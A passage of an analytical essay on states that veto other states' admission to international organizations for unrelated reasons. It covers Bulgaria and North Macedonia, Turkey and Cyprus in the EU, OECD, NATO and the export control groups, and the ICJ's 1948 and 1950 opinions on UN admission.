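Mickoski's party opposed the compromise and won power in 2024. He fears that Bulgaria will follow the amendment with new demands, and the country's experience after Prespa gives him reason to. In September 2026 he offered to amend the constitution if the change took effect only after every member state had ratified North Macedonia's accession, according to DTT-NET's *North Macedonia's PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026). This would protect North Macedonia against a further veto, but Bulgaria would have to give up its last chance to block accession before it got the amendment. Croatia's conduct after joining the EU shows why an incumbent might refuse.

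North Macedonia must now also produce an action plan on minority rights, which Mickoski says all 27 member states have to accept before the amendments can begin. Republika English's *The importance of the minority rights action plan* (2026) reports that in October he said one member state did not accept it. The Commission had already listed the plan in 2025 among the work needed to open the first cluster, according to WeBalkans' *2025 Enlargement Package shows progress towards EU membership for key enlargement partners*. The plan gives Bulgaria an earlier chance to block the process than the one the 2022 compromise was meant to remove.

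The Commission reported on 4 November 2026 that North Macedonia had made no progress in its accession talks, mainly because it had not changed its constitution, according to Mediapool's *ЕК: Северна Македония не се приближава към ЕС* (2026). By then, North Macedonia and Bulgaria had not held direct talks for about two years. Their foreign ministers have since met in Sofia on the initiative of the Commission's president, the news aggregator TIME.mk reports. On 30 November North Macedonia's president, Gordana Siljanovska-Davkova, said in a television interview that her government had sent Bulgaria the action plan and received a reply, which she had not yet seen, according to the Macedonian news site Press24. The next day Mickoski repeated that he would discuss the constitutional amendments only after the plan, the newspaper Nova Makedonija reported.

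### How the block spread to Albania

Bulgaria's veto of North Macedonia also stopped Albania, with which Bulgaria had no dispute. EU governments had been advancing the two candidates together, so Albania also waited twenty months, from November 2020 to July 2022, for its talks to open. It then risked having to wait for North Macedonia to amend its constitution. In September 2024 the member states separated the two bids, and Albania opened its first cluster of negotiating chapters that October.

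The separation greatly sped up Albania's progress. About a year later the Commission noted that Albania had opened four clusters in twelve months and was close to opening the last one, according to BTA's *Brussels Presents Assessment Reports on EU Enlargement Countries*. Vreme's *Severna Makedonija i EU* reports that by November 2026 Albania was approaching membership, while North Macedonia had still not opened a cluster. Pairing was only part of the reason for Albania's delay, since Greece had also held it up over the jailing of an ethnic Greek who had been elected mayor of an Albanian town.

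Pairing two applicants can put pressure on a blocker, because supporters of each have a reason to object. It also gives the blocker two applications to hold up instead of one, so the blocker can demand more in return for its consent. Separating the applicants lets the one without a dispute move ahead, but leaves the other more isolated. If Albania joins first, North Macedonia will need Albania's consent as well.

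### What a declaration is worth

A pledge backed only by a declaration can still deter an incumbent from blocking admission to minor organizations. In the earlier bargaining example, an incumbent could expect to gain half of what membership was worth to the applicant. Suppose it would also lose 20 units of reputation by breaking a pledge. If membership of a minor body is worth 10, a block would gain the incumbent only 5, so it keeps its word. If membership of a major alliance is worth 100, a block would gain it 50, more than it loses in reputation, so it breaks the pledge. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Greece's record with the 15 organizations and with NATO.

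A declaration also does most of its damage to a state when it is issued. Once the court had ruled against Greece, continuing to block probably did little further harm to its reputation, so the ruling gave Greece little reason to lower its demand. A penalty that lasted as long as the block, such as the loss of a membership benefit, would have led Greece to demand less. The allies could have imposed a political penalty of this kind by pressing Greece to comply, but they adopted its condition as their own.

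From 2002, either side could also lawfully withdraw from the accord with a year's notice, but Greece never did. It apparently valued the rest of the bargain, including the limits on its neighbour's use of symbols, more than avoiding a breach. Linking a no-block pledge to terms the incumbent wants therefore discourages it from leaving the treaty, but not from breaking the pledge.

Even a fully enforced pledge binds only the state that makes it. Suppose that Greece and Bulgaria each had a 40% chance of blocking the EU talks over a grievance at some stage, and each of the other 25 members had a 1% chance. If they act independently, the chance of at least one block is 72%. An enforced pledge from Greece would reduce it only to 53%. The Commission's 2026 proposal for a pledge by new EU members would cover more states over time, but existing members such as Bulgaria could still block North Macedonia.

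## How one dispute spreads across organizations: Turkey, Cyprus and the export control groups

Turkey and Cyprus can each retaliate when the other blocks it, whereas North Macedonia had no veto over anything Greece or Bulgaria wanted. Turkey belongs to NATO, the OECD and all four groups that coordinate export controls on weapons technology. Cyprus belongs to the European Union, which Turkey applied to join in 1987. Each has used its membership against the other for more than twenty years.

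### Why Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus

Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960 under a constitution that divided power between its Greek majority and Turkish minority. This arrangement collapsed in fighting at the end of 1963, and Greek Cypriots have run the government alone since then. In 1964 the UN Security Council sent peacekeepers with that government's consent, and most states took this as confirmation that the government still represented the whole island. In 1974, after a coup backed by the military regime in Greece, Turkey invaded and occupied roughly the northern third of the island. Turkish Cypriots declared a separate state there in 1983. The Security Council called the declaration legally invalid, and only Turkey recognises the state.

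Turkey argues that the 1960 republic was a partnership between Greek and Turkish Cypriots, and that it ended when Turkish Cypriots lost their place in the government. It therefore says the authorities in Nicosia represent only Greek Cypriots, and that an organization that admits them as "Cyprus" lets them act for Turkish Cypriots, whom they do not govern. Few other governments accept this argument. The European Commission's *Türkiye 2025 Report* (2025) notes that Turkey still refuses to recognize the Republic of Cyprus and repeatedly advocates two states on the island, contrary to UN resolutions.

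Turkey can refuse to recognize Cyprus without blocking its admission, because belonging to the same organization as a government does not amount to recognizing it. Both countries are members of the UN, the WTO and the Council of Europe. Turkey's objection is better understood as political, because each new seat strengthens the Greek Cypriot claim to be the island's only government.

The EU's decision to admit Cyprus made the dispute harder to settle. In April 2004 both communities voted on a UN plan to reunify the island. About 65% of Turkish Cypriots accepted it and 76% of Greek Cypriots rejected it. A week later Cyprus joined the EU, still divided, and gained a veto over Turkey's application.

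### Where Turkey blocks Cyprus

The OECD invites new members only by unanimous decision. In 2007 the EU wanted the OECD to admit the newer EU states as a bloc but backed down when Turkey objected, according to *Turkey resists, EU backtracks on OECD membership for Greek Cyprus* (2007), a Turkish Daily News report based on Turkish sources. Turkey has no general objection to EU members joining. In January 2022 the OECD opened talks with six countries, including Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania but not Cyprus, and the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opening of OECD Accession Discussions with Six Candidate Countries* (2022) stressed that Turkey had supported the decision.

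The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), decides by consensus. An American diplomatic cable from December 2004, reproduced in Scoop's *Wassenaar Membership Expansion*, records Turkey's explanation for opposing Cyprus's admission. A senior Turkish official said members should judge each applicant on what it could contribute, regardless of which other organizations it belonged to. According to the cable, Turkey would probably not change its position without new information about how Cyprus would benefit the group.

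This argument is legitimate on its own, since NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* lists producing or exporting arms or dual-use goods among the membership criteria, and Cyprus has a small industry. But in 2005 the group admitted Malta, a smaller island with little arms production, and Turkey did not block it. The cable also reports that European governments were pressing Turkey to drop its opposition before an EU summit that month. The summit gave Turkey a date for opening EU membership talks, and Cyprus remained outside Wassenaar.

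NATO's consensus rule gives Turkey a further veto. Cyprus is not in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's programme for non-members, and could not join if Turkey objected. Under arrangements from 2002 and 2003, only EU states that belong to NATO or to the partnership may take part in the closest forms of NATO-EU cooperation. Turkey insists on this condition and the EU is reluctant to meet without Cyprus, one of its members, so formal NATO-EU meetings have covered little. When both organizations had missions in Kosovo and Afghanistan, their staff, including soldiers and police from states with no stake in the Cyprus dispute, had to rely on informal local arrangements for protection and information.

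Turkey has also blocked Cyprus from attending the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva as an observer. The conference has 65 members and admits observers by consensus. According to Business Recorder, Turkey had for years let Cyprus attend and recorded its displeasure in a letter at the end of each session. As tension between the two countries grew, Turkey's representative refused Cyprus's request, though every other applicant was admitted as an observer.

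### Where Cyprus blocks Turkey

The EU opened membership talks with Turkey in October 2005 and divided them into 35 chapters, each covering one area of law or policy. All member states must agree to open a chapter and again to close it, so Cyprus has about seventy chances to object.

In June 2006, EUobserver's *Cyprus blocks opening of first chapter in EU-Turkey talks* reported that Cyprus was holding up the first chapter, on science and research, days before ministers were due to open it. After a weekend of negotiation, the ministers opened and provisionally closed the chapter on the planned day. It is still the only chapter that Turkey has closed.

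The next block was more relevant to membership, because an applicant that won't apply an existing agreement to one member gives all of them reason to doubt it. Turkey has had a customs union with the EU since 1996, and in 2005 it signed a protocol extending it to the ten states that had joined the year before, including Cyprus. It then refused to open its ports and airports to Cypriot ships and aircraft. In December 2006 the EU froze eight chapters related to the customs union in Turkey's accession talks and decided not to close any more until Turkey complied.

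A few days after that decision, Cyprus's foreign minister, George Lillikas, said that nobody should expect any chapter to open while Turkey was vetoing Cyprus's membership of international organizations. He was referring to the OECD and NATO-EU talks, according to PanARMENIAN.Net's *Cypriot FM* (2006). Unlike the customs demand, this threat of retaliation had nothing to do with Turkey's readiness for the EU. In December 2009 Cyprus blocked six more chapters on its own, including those on energy, the courts and foreign policy.

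In October 2014 a Turkish survey ship entered waters in which Cyprus claims exclusive economic rights. Cyprus then decided to block all progress in Turkey's EU accession talks, as Protothema reported in *Cyprus to block talks on Turkey’s accession to EU after EEZ violation* (2014). But it let two chapters open in December 2015 and June 2016, when the EU needed Turkey's help to reduce the number of refugees arriving in Greece, and continued to block six others.

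In June 2019 Cyprus threatened to block two EU applicants with which it had no quarrel, Albania and North Macedonia, over Turkish drilling for gas off the island. Daily Sabah's *Greek Cyprus threatens to veto EU enlargement over row with Turkey* (2019) reported that Cyprus might veto the opening of their membership talks to make the EU support it. Daily Sabah is close to the Turkish government, but Reuters contributed to the report. Ministers postponed the decision on the two candidates, though France and others had their own reasons for the delay. A month later the EU cut some of its funding for Turkey.

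Cyprus's chapter vetoes matter less now because Turkey's accession talks have been at a standstill since 2018 over the state of its courts and democracy. Lifting the vetoes would not restart the talks on its own. The European Parliament's *2025 Commission report on Türkiye* records a vote of 381 to 107, with 171 abstentions, for a resolution that rules out a restart without real progress in those areas.

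The dispute has since moved to programmes that stop short of membership:

- Turkey wants an updated customs union. In July 2026 its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, told reporters that Cyprus was holding this up against the wishes of most member states, according to the Cyprus Mail.
- At a summit in Budapest in November 2024, President Erdoğan spoke of joining the European Defence Agency, which helps EU states develop and buy weapons together. Cyprus has long opposed any formal link. Its president, Nikos Christodoulides, said that Turkey's path to the EU depended on "substantive developments" in the Cyprus dispute, as the Cyprus Mail's *Christodoulides and Erdogan meet in Budapest* (2024) reported.
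- SAFE, a €150 billion EU scheme of defence loans, lets some outside countries take part. In October 2025 Christodoulides said that no country that occupies territory or threatens members' security could do so, in remarks reprinted by AVİM (2025), a research centre in Ankara. Turkey had no agreement by the deadline of 30 November. South Korea missed it too, so Cyprus may not have been the only obstacle.

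The SAFE condition seems related to the fund itself, since a member with foreign troops on its territory has an obvious interest in who benefits from common defence money. The customs union is different because the delay hurts exporters across the EU as well as in Turkey. Fidan complained in Vienna that "a country with a population of under one million" could obstruct Europe's strategy, according to Politis' *Fidan Criticises Cyprus Over EU Deadlock*. Turkey has used the same kind of veto rule in NATO, most recently against Finland and Sweden.

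### Who gets into the export control groups

The four export control groups are where an unrelated dispute could most harm other states' security. Their members agree which materials, machines and software need an export licence, and share information about buyers who may be building weapons. All four work by consensus. None has a founding treaty, so their guidelines are politically but not legally binding. The membership figures in the table are for the end of 2023 and come from Brockmann and Héau's *The multilateral export control regimes*.

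| Group | Controls | Participants | Last state admitted | Turkey joined | Cyprus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological weapons | 43, including the EU | India, 2018 | 2000 | Member since 2000 |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) | Nuclear technology | 48 | Serbia, 2013 | 2000 | Member since 2000 |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) | Missiles and drones | 35 | India, 2016 | 1997 | Outside, follows the rules |
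| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | India, 2017 | 1996 | Outside |

Cyprus belongs to the two groups it joined in the same year as Turkey, but remains outside the two where Turkey was already a member. This pattern is consistent with the first to join gaining a veto over its rival. The timing may also have helped, since the EU had recognised Turkey as a candidate in December 1999 and relations were unusually good in 2000. Turkey has worked alongside Cyprus in two export control groups for a quarter of a century without recognising it.

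Turkey's opposition probably only partly explains why Cyprus is outside the MTCR. Estonia and Latvia are also outside, although Turkey has no comparable dispute with either. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, the partners consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation efforts and has effective export controls. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* reports that several applications are pending and that China's is still under review.

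India's record shows the effect of one member more clearly. India joined the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement within about two years, but it remains outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the only one of the four to which China belongs. China's veto does not fully explain India's exclusion, because India's position outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty also matters more in a nuclear group. As an MTCR member, India can now block China's admission there.

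### What Cyprus's absence costs

Cyprus can apply an export control group's rules without being a member or having a vote on them. The EU copies the four groups' control lists into a regulation that binds every member state, so a Cypriot exporter needs a licence for the same dual-use goods as a French one. According to Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024), EU states mainly follow the Wassenaar lists.

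Because Cyprus is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, it lacks direct access to members' reports of the export licences they have refused. Suppose Japan refuses to license a precision machine tool because it suspects that the buyer makes weapons. Japan reports the refusal to the other Wassenaar members, and a French licensing officer who later gets an order from the same buyer can look it up. A Cypriot officer would learn of the refusal only if another government passed on the warning. EU states share their own refusals with Cyprus, but this does not cover refusals by Japan, Britain or the United States. The gap matters more than the size of Cypriot industry suggests, because Cyprus has one of the EU's largest shipping registers and many foreign-owned trading companies.

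The MTCR has no observers, but since 2014 it has recognised outside states that formally commit to its guidelines and control lists as "adherents". Cyprus became the fourth in 2023, after Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. According to Brockmann and Héau, adherents get briefings on changes to the lists, invitations to technical meetings, talks with the chair and access to some of the presentations that licensing and enforcement officials give one another. They take no part in decisions. The Australia Group has a similar arrangement, which only Kazakhstan has used.

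Adherence lets the group extend its controls to a state whose membership one partner opposes. It also weakens the case for admitting that state and takes away some of the state's bargaining power, since the group already has most of what it wanted.

The Cyprus dispute is a small part of the groups' difficulty reaching consensus. Russia belongs to three of the four, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine it has prevented agreement on new chairs and public statements. Brazil chaired the MTCR and the NSG at the same time because so few states were acceptable to Russia. Russia also reportedly blocked American proposals to control some quantum technologies, and the Dutch trade minister expected it to block controls on machines that make advanced chips. The United States and some of its allies have responded by agreeing on controls among themselves.

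Each new member adds another government that can stop such decisions, which gives incumbents a legitimate reason to hesitate over any applicant but does not explain why they should hesitate over Montenegro in particular. Montenegro began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago and believes it meets every condition. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a republished RFE/RL report, cites a government document that blames Russia for obstructing new members. Russia's embassy did not reply to RFE/RL's questions. The two countries' relations have been tense for more than a decade, mainly over Montenegro's accession to NATO and Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

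That block also affects accession to the EU. The European Commission lists joining Wassenaar among Montenegro's accession tasks, and recorded no progress on it in 2025. Russia can therefore keep Montenegro from completing one of these tasks, even though Russia is not an EU member. The EU could avoid this by asking Montenegro to apply the Wassenaar rules, which Montenegro can do without Russia's consent, instead of asking it to join.

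### The 2026 climate conference

Turkey hosted COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya in November 2026. Cyprus held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU for the first half of that year, so its officials were supposed to coordinate with Turkey on behalf of all 27 members. Weise (2026) reported in *Turkey freezes Cyprus out of COP31 climate summit preparations* in May that Turkey had kept Cyprus out of briefings and was refusing meetings that Cyprus requested for the EU.

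The first incident was on 27 March, when Turkey's environment minister presented the COP31 climate conference at UN headquarters in New York. Turkey did not invite Cyprus, and objected when Cypriot officials tried to attend with the EU delegation, according to diplomats cited in the Cyprus Mail's *Turkey warned against not inviting Cyprus to Cop31 summit* (2026). Cyprus also missed a meeting in Tokyo. In June, EU officials called the exclusion unacceptable, Abnett and Gumrukcu reported for Reuters in *EU warns Turkey over 'unacceptable' snub of Cyprus in climate summit preparations* (2026).

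Turkish officials said they had no obligation to invite an entity that Turkey does not recognize, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye Greek Cyprus dispute over COP31 invitation issue*. SigmaLive's *EU condemns Turkey over exclusion of Cyprus from COP31* reports that they also argued Cyprus had received invitations to everything the UN coordinated and had missed only meetings that Turkey organized nationally.

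The distinction matters because Turkey had no vote on whether Cyprus could take part in the negotiations. A Commission spokeswoman pointed out that Cyprus is a party to the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement, according to Politis' *Brussels Push Back After Turkey Bars Cyprus From COP31 Climate Preparations*. The Commission also raised the matter with the UN and with Australia, which presided over the negotiations. Christodoulides received an official invitation after diplomatic intervention and European pressure, according to Newpost's *Χριστοδουλίδης στην COP31* (2026). On 11 November he attended the leaders' summit, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres received him.

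Control over invitations thus gives a host less power than a veto over admission gives a member. Turkey delayed and embarrassed Cyprus, but Cyprus already had its seat, and Turkey needed the other parties to make its conference a success.

### Two shorter disputes

In February 2012 two Italian marines guarding an oil tanker shot dead two Indian fishermen off the coast of Kerala, apparently taking them for pirates. India began criminal proceedings. One marine went home in 2014 for medical treatment, but the other was still living at Italy's embassy in Delhi when India applied to join the MTCR in June 2015. The regime's partners did not agree to admit India that October. Indian newspapers reported that Italy had objected because of the marines. Italy did not confirm this.

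By then the two governments had taken the case to international arbitration. In April 2016 the tribunal asked them to arrange the second marine's return while it considered the case, and in late May India's Supreme Court let him leave. The partners then used a silence procedure, under which a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Nobody objected, and India joined on 27 June, a month after the marine left.

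The sequence strongly suggests a link but does not prove one. India had American support and had just strengthened its application by joining the Hague Code of Conduct, a related agreement on missiles. If Italy did hold out for its marine, the tribunal made his release easier, because India could present it as compliance with a court rather than a concession. The tribunal did not rule on the dispute itself until 2020, when it found that India could not prosecute the marines but was owed compensation. India's Supreme Court closed the case in 2021 after Italy paid.

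Israel's objection to Indonesia joining the OECD has not been resolved in this way. Indonesia, which has no diplomatic relations with Israel, sought to join in 2023, and Israel, a member since 2010, opposed opening talks. The OECD opened them in February 2024 after its members agreed that Indonesia would need diplomatic relations with every member before the organization decided on its admission. The secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, set out this condition in a letter to Israel's foreign minister.

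Indonesia's foreign ministry replied that its position had not changed. In May 2025 President Prabowo Subianto said that Indonesia would recognise Israel once Israel recognised a Palestinian state. Indonesia still had no relations with Israel when it submitted its first self-assessment to the OECD in June. The compromise had let the technical work begin by moving the block to the last step, where Israel has a veto anyway.

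Israel's demand is somewhat relevant to the OECD's work, since members review one another's policies and send officials to one another's capitals. But if it were a general rule, incumbents could easily abuse it by refusing to recognise applicants they wanted to keep out. Cyprus, for example, could never satisfy it while Turkey refused relations.

### Does retaliation deter blocks or multiply them?

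There is little sign that the threat of retaliation has deterred Turkey from blocking Cyprus. In theory, such a threat should make blocking less attractive, just as displeasure from other members does. Turkey should let Cyprus into the OECD if it expects to lose more in the EU than it gains by keeping Cyprus out. But after Cyprus gained its EU veto in May 2004, Turkey opposed Cyprus at Wassenaar that December, in the OECD in 2007 and over the climate conference in 2026. Turkey's vetoes have not restrained Cyprus either. Fear of retaliation may have prevented other blocks, but there would be no record of them.

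The evidence that retaliation multiplies blocks is stronger but still limited. In 2006 Lillikas directly linked the two sets of vetoes. But Turkey was already opposing Cyprus at Wassenaar a year and a half before Cyprus first held up a chapter, and Cyprus acted in 2014 and 2019 because of ships, not vetoes. Most of the blocks seem to come from the dispute over the island itself, which would give both governments reasons to obstruct each other even without retaliation.

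Cyprus's threat to veto Turkey's EU membership carries less weight when Turkey is unlikely to get in anyway. If membership is worth 100 to Turkey, a veto puts 50 at risk when Turkey thinks it has a 50% chance of getting in, but only 5 when it thinks the chance is 5%. These numbers are invented, but Turkey's prospects of membership did fall sharply between 2005 and 2018. This may be why Cyprus now puts more effort into the customs union and defence programmes, which Turkey could realistically obtain.

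Retaliation also deters only if the other side can end it by changing its behaviour. Cyprus has at various times tied Turkey's progress toward EU membership to the customs protocol, Turkey's OECD veto, drilling at sea and a settlement of the whole dispute. A Turkish government that let Cyprus into the OECD could not be sure that Cyprus would unblock even one negotiating chapter in return.

A direct exchange would avoid that problem, and in 2010 NATO's secretary-general, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, pressed for something close to one. He urged the EU to give Turkey a security agreement and a link with the European Defence Agency, and wanted Turkey to accept NATO cooperation with all EU members in return. Turkey and Cyprus would each have gained something it had long wanted, but neither lifted its block.

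## What the law says about voting no for an unrelated reason

Turkey and Cyprus seldom have to justify their objections under a rule about which reasons are acceptable, but members of the United Nations formally do. The main ruling is the International Court of Justice's 1948 advisory opinion, *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations*, which held that members may not add to the conditions for admission in the UN Charter. Members have continued to bargain over admissions, partly because nobody can prove why a government votes as it does.

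### Five conditions and two organs

The International Court of Justice read Article 4 of the United Nations Charter as setting five conditions for membership. An applicant must be a state, be "peace-loving", accept the Charter's obligations, and, in the organization's judgment, be able and willing to carry them out. Acceptance is easy to check because the applicant declares it formally, but the other four conditions require judgment.

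The Security Council and the General Assembly both exercise that judgment. The Council first makes a recommendation, and the Assembly, where every member has one vote, then decides by a two-thirds majority. The Council now has fifteen members, and a recommendation requires nine votes. Until the mid-1960s it had eleven members, and a recommendation required seven. Each of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can also veto a recommendation, so an applicant can fail either because it has too few supporters or because one permanent member opposes it.

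### Each side refuses the other's candidates

In August 1946 the United States proposed admitting eight applicants together, including communist Albania and Mongolia, Ireland and Portugal. The Soviet Union refused and insisted on considering each separately. A year later the two sides had switched positions. Five states that had fought on Germany's side had signed peace treaties and applied to join. Most of the Council wanted to admit Italy and Finland but not Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which had come under Soviet control. The Soviet Union said it would vote for Italy and Finland only if the other Council members agreed to admit all five. Philadelpho Azevedo, one of the judges in 1948, observed that when governments reversed their positions, they used almost the same arguments their opponents had used before.

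The United States and its allies had a majority on the Security Council, so they could defeat Soviet-backed candidates by not voting for them. The Soviet Union was outnumbered and had to use its veto. In September 1952 its delegate, Jacob Malik, vetoed Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos, which the other ten members all supported. TIME's *United Nations Five More Nyets* counts these as Soviet vetoes 51 to 55. Malik offered to stop vetoing a list of Western-backed applicants if the Council accepted five communist ones, and the Council refused. A count of vetoes therefore makes the Soviet Union look like the only obstacle, because it leaves out the applicants that the United States and its allies blocked.

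According to the UN record of a committee debate in December 1955, speakers said the organization had admitted only nine states since its founding and none since 1950, while 21 applications were waiting.

### The 1948 opinion

In November 1947 the Assembly asked the court whether a member may legally make its consent depend on conditions that Article 4 does not mention. In particular, it asked whether a member that agrees an applicant meets Article 4's conditions may still insist that other states enter at the same time. The court answered no to both, by nine votes to six.

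The court relied mainly on the wording of Article 4. It reasoned that a text listing the conditions for admission also settles the grounds for refusal, because the list would be pointless if members could add to it. The second paragraph of the article provides for the admission of "any such State", meaning any state that meets the conditions in the first. If those conditions were only a minimum, members would have an almost unlimited power to invent more. The Council's own rules of procedure also required it to decide whether an applicant met the listed conditions, and mentioned no others. The court answered the objection that the Council and the Assembly are political bodies by saying that such bodies must still obey the treaty that created them.

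The demand for simultaneous admission also failed because it had nothing to do with the applicant. Italy could not make the Council accept Bulgaria. The court held that members must consider and vote on each application separately, because otherwise they could not establish whether a particular applicant qualified.

On this reasoning, a member that demands a military base or a trade concession in return for its vote breaks the Charter. But the court also allowed members to weigh anything that they could "reasonably and in good faith" link to the five conditions. It added that those conditions are so elastic that they exclude no relevant political factor. Azevedo, who voted with the majority, thought that an applicant's human rights record, its conduct in the war or the extent of its diplomatic relations could all justify a refusal.

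### The case for treating admission as politics

Four of the six dissenters, Jules Basdevant of France, Bohdan Winiarski of Poland, Arnold McNair of Britain and John Read of Canada, wrote a joint opinion. Their nationalities suggest that the disagreement did not simply follow Cold War lines. They argued that the Charter could have let states join automatically by signing, as some treaties do, but instead required decisions by the UN's two main political organs. Because a political organ considers a question from every side, they reasoned, its members may vote on political grounds unless the treaty clearly forbids it. In their view Article 4 did not forbid it, because it made the five conditions necessary but not sufficient.

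The drafting history also supported the dissenters. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, the committee that drafted the conditions reported that listing them did not prevent members from bringing in "considerations of all kinds". The majority did not address this evidence because it considered the text clear enough without the drafting records. The dissenters' explanation for the open wording is also plausible. Nobody in 1945 could foresee which states would break up, merge or become independent, or how their admission would affect international peace.

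The dissenters believed that members still had to act in good faith and in line with the UN's purposes, and could not admit a state that failed the conditions. In practice this is close to the majority's view, under which a member may raise almost any political concern that it can honestly connect with the criteria. The two views clearly differ only when a member concedes that an applicant qualifies and refuses it anyway. According to Milovan Zoričić, a Yugoslav judge who dissented separately, the records contained only one case of a member openly making its vote conditional, the Soviet demand about the five former enemies.

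### What a member says and what it wants

The court limited its answer to the conditions members say they attach to their votes, explaining that the reasons in a government's mind are "subject to no control". Members still have to follow Article 4 when they vote, but nobody can check whether they do.

The four joint dissenters found this distinction strange because it would leave a member free to vote for a reason that it was not allowed to mention, which would discourage honest discussion. Zoričić and the Soviet judge, Sergei Krylov, both predicted hypocrisy, since a government that could not admit its real reason would present another. Azevedo pointed out that members have no duty to explain their votes, and that a member that does so exposes its reasons to examination. A member that wanted to block an applicant for an unrelated reason would therefore be safer giving no explanation.

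Even an open breach has few consequences. An advisory opinion is not binding, and no court can cancel a vote in the Council. Alejandro Alvarez, a Chilean judge in the majority, called voting for unrelated reasons an abuse of right, but conceded that the only penalty was public disapproval. North Macedonia was in a stronger position when it sued Greece, because Greece had made a promise in a treaty, accepted the court's jurisdiction over that promise and announced its veto publicly.

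Two early disputes show how easily a grievance can fit the criteria. Afghanistan voted against admitting Pakistan in the Assembly in September 1947 because of a frontier dispute, and dropped its objection three weeks later because diplomats were about to settle it. France opposed admitting Siam, now Thailand, which had taken territory from French Indochina in 1941. Krylov thought Article 4 could justify both objections. A state that holds its neighbour's land may not be peace-loving, but the neighbour also has the most to gain from making that objection.

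The outcomes differed because of the voting rules. Afghanistan had one vote among more than fifty in the Assembly, so it could not keep Pakistan out. France had a veto in the Council, and Siam became a member in December 1946, the month after it agreed to return the territory.

### Why the Assembly cannot overrule the Council

The Council remained deadlocked after the 1948 opinion, and some members looked for a way around the deadlock. Argentina argued that the Assembly could admit a state without the Council's recommendation. In November 1949 the Assembly asked the court whether this was right.

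The International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to two, in its *Advisory Opinion of 3 March 1950*, that the General Assembly cannot admit a state without a recommendation from the Security Council. Under Article 4 of the UN Charter, the Assembly decides "upon the recommendation" of the Council, so the recommendation must come first and the decision rests on it. The Charter does not place the Council below the Assembly, and it does not let the Assembly treat a failed Council vote as a recommendation.

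The court did not decide whether a veto could defeat a recommendation that had the necessary seven votes, because the Assembly had not asked it to. In the 1955 debate, Australia's delegate, Sir Percy Spender, used this open question to argue that a recommendation was not the kind of decision the veto covered, so the Assembly had always been free to act on seven votes. The Council never accepted this argument, and permanent members still veto applicants.

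Under the two opinions, a permanent member that vetoes an applicant for a forbidden reason breaks the Charter, but the veto still counts and the applicant has no remedy.

### The package deal of 1955

The deadlock ended with the kind of bargain the court had disallowed. In December 1955 Canada and 27 other states proposed that the Council consider all eighteen applicants "about which no problem of unification" arose, which left out divided Korea and Vietnam. Cuba tried to add references to Article 4 and the 1948 opinion, but lost each vote by about 38 to 7. The Assembly adopted the proposal by 52 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations yearbook for 1955.

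The Council voted on 13 December. China, whose seat the government in Taipei then held, vetoed Mongolia, saying it was not independent. The Soviet Union vetoed all thirteen non-communist applicants on the list. That left only Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania, which the other members refused to recommend on their own. The next day the Soviet delegate withdrew his vetoes and proposed the same list without Mongolia and Japan. The Council approved it by 8 votes to none, with Belgium, China and the United States abstaining, and that evening the Assembly admitted all sixteen states, raising UN membership from 60 to 76.

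Nothing about Ireland or Italy had changed overnight, so the Soviet vetoes of 13 December cannot have been based on whether either country qualified. Voting records rarely show an unrelated motive so clearly.

Supporters pointed out that both the Assembly and the Council had voted on each state separately. France had abstained in the Assembly because it thought the deal departed from the Charter, but it supported the list in the Council because of the separate votes. Those votes followed the procedure the court had described, but they did not change the bargain. The Soviet delegate said openly that he regarded the list as a single recommendation, which would have to return to the Council if the Assembly altered it.

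The deal also raised the opposite legal problem of governments voting for states they considered unqualified. A government that honestly believed all sixteen states qualified broke no rule by voting for them. But Spender told the committee that Australia had not considered Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania qualified, and that accepting the package was "tantamount to doing away with Article 4". He supported it anyway, arguing that political considerations had to override legal principles if the UN was to solve the problem. Even the 1948 dissenters, who thought members could refuse a qualified state, did not think they could admit an unqualified one. The United States was more cautious and abstained on the communist applicants, letting them in without voting for them.

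Japan had to wait another year. The United States asked the Council to recommend Japan alone, and the Soviet Union vetoed the proposal because it left out Mongolia. Japan joined in December 1956 and Mongolia in 1961.

The 1948 opinion influenced the debate in the years before the deal. In a speech reprinted by Taiwan Today, an opponent of the deal said that since the opinion every delegation outside the Soviet bloc had considered package deals unconstitutional. That overstates the law's influence. The opinion suited governments that were already resisting the Soviet demand, and most of them put it aside once they wanted a settlement. The opinion may even have prolonged the deadlock by giving them a principled reason to refuse a compromise like the one the United States had itself suggested in 1946. Admissions became much faster after the deal, as EBSCO's *United Nations Admits Sixteen New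 Members* notes, though decolonization was also creating many new states.

### Vietnam and Palestine

In August 1975 the United States vetoed separate applications from North and South Vietnam, both by then under communist rule. The Council had declined to consider South Korea's application, and the American delegate said his government would not accept a principle of universal membership that applied only to some states. The United States was willing to admit all three. The Assembly asked the Council to reconsider, and the United States vetoed both applications again in September. The American objection closely resembled the Soviet condition of 1947 because it concerned the treatment of another applicant.

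Vietnam, by then a single state, applied again in 1976. This time the United States based its veto on the applicant's conduct. It argued that Vietnam had not properly accounted for American servicemen missing since the war, which cast doubt on its willingness to carry out the Charter's obligations. That argument fits the fifth condition, and a government might sincerely believe it. The missing men were a humanitarian matter, and Vietnam had promised in the 1973 peace agreement to help find them. But the demand also served an American interest in a bilateral dispute. In 1977 a new American administration did not block the application. Vietnam had returned some remains and promised further help, but was still far from accounting for all the missing. The change of government in Washington probably mattered at least as much as the change in Vietnam's conduct.

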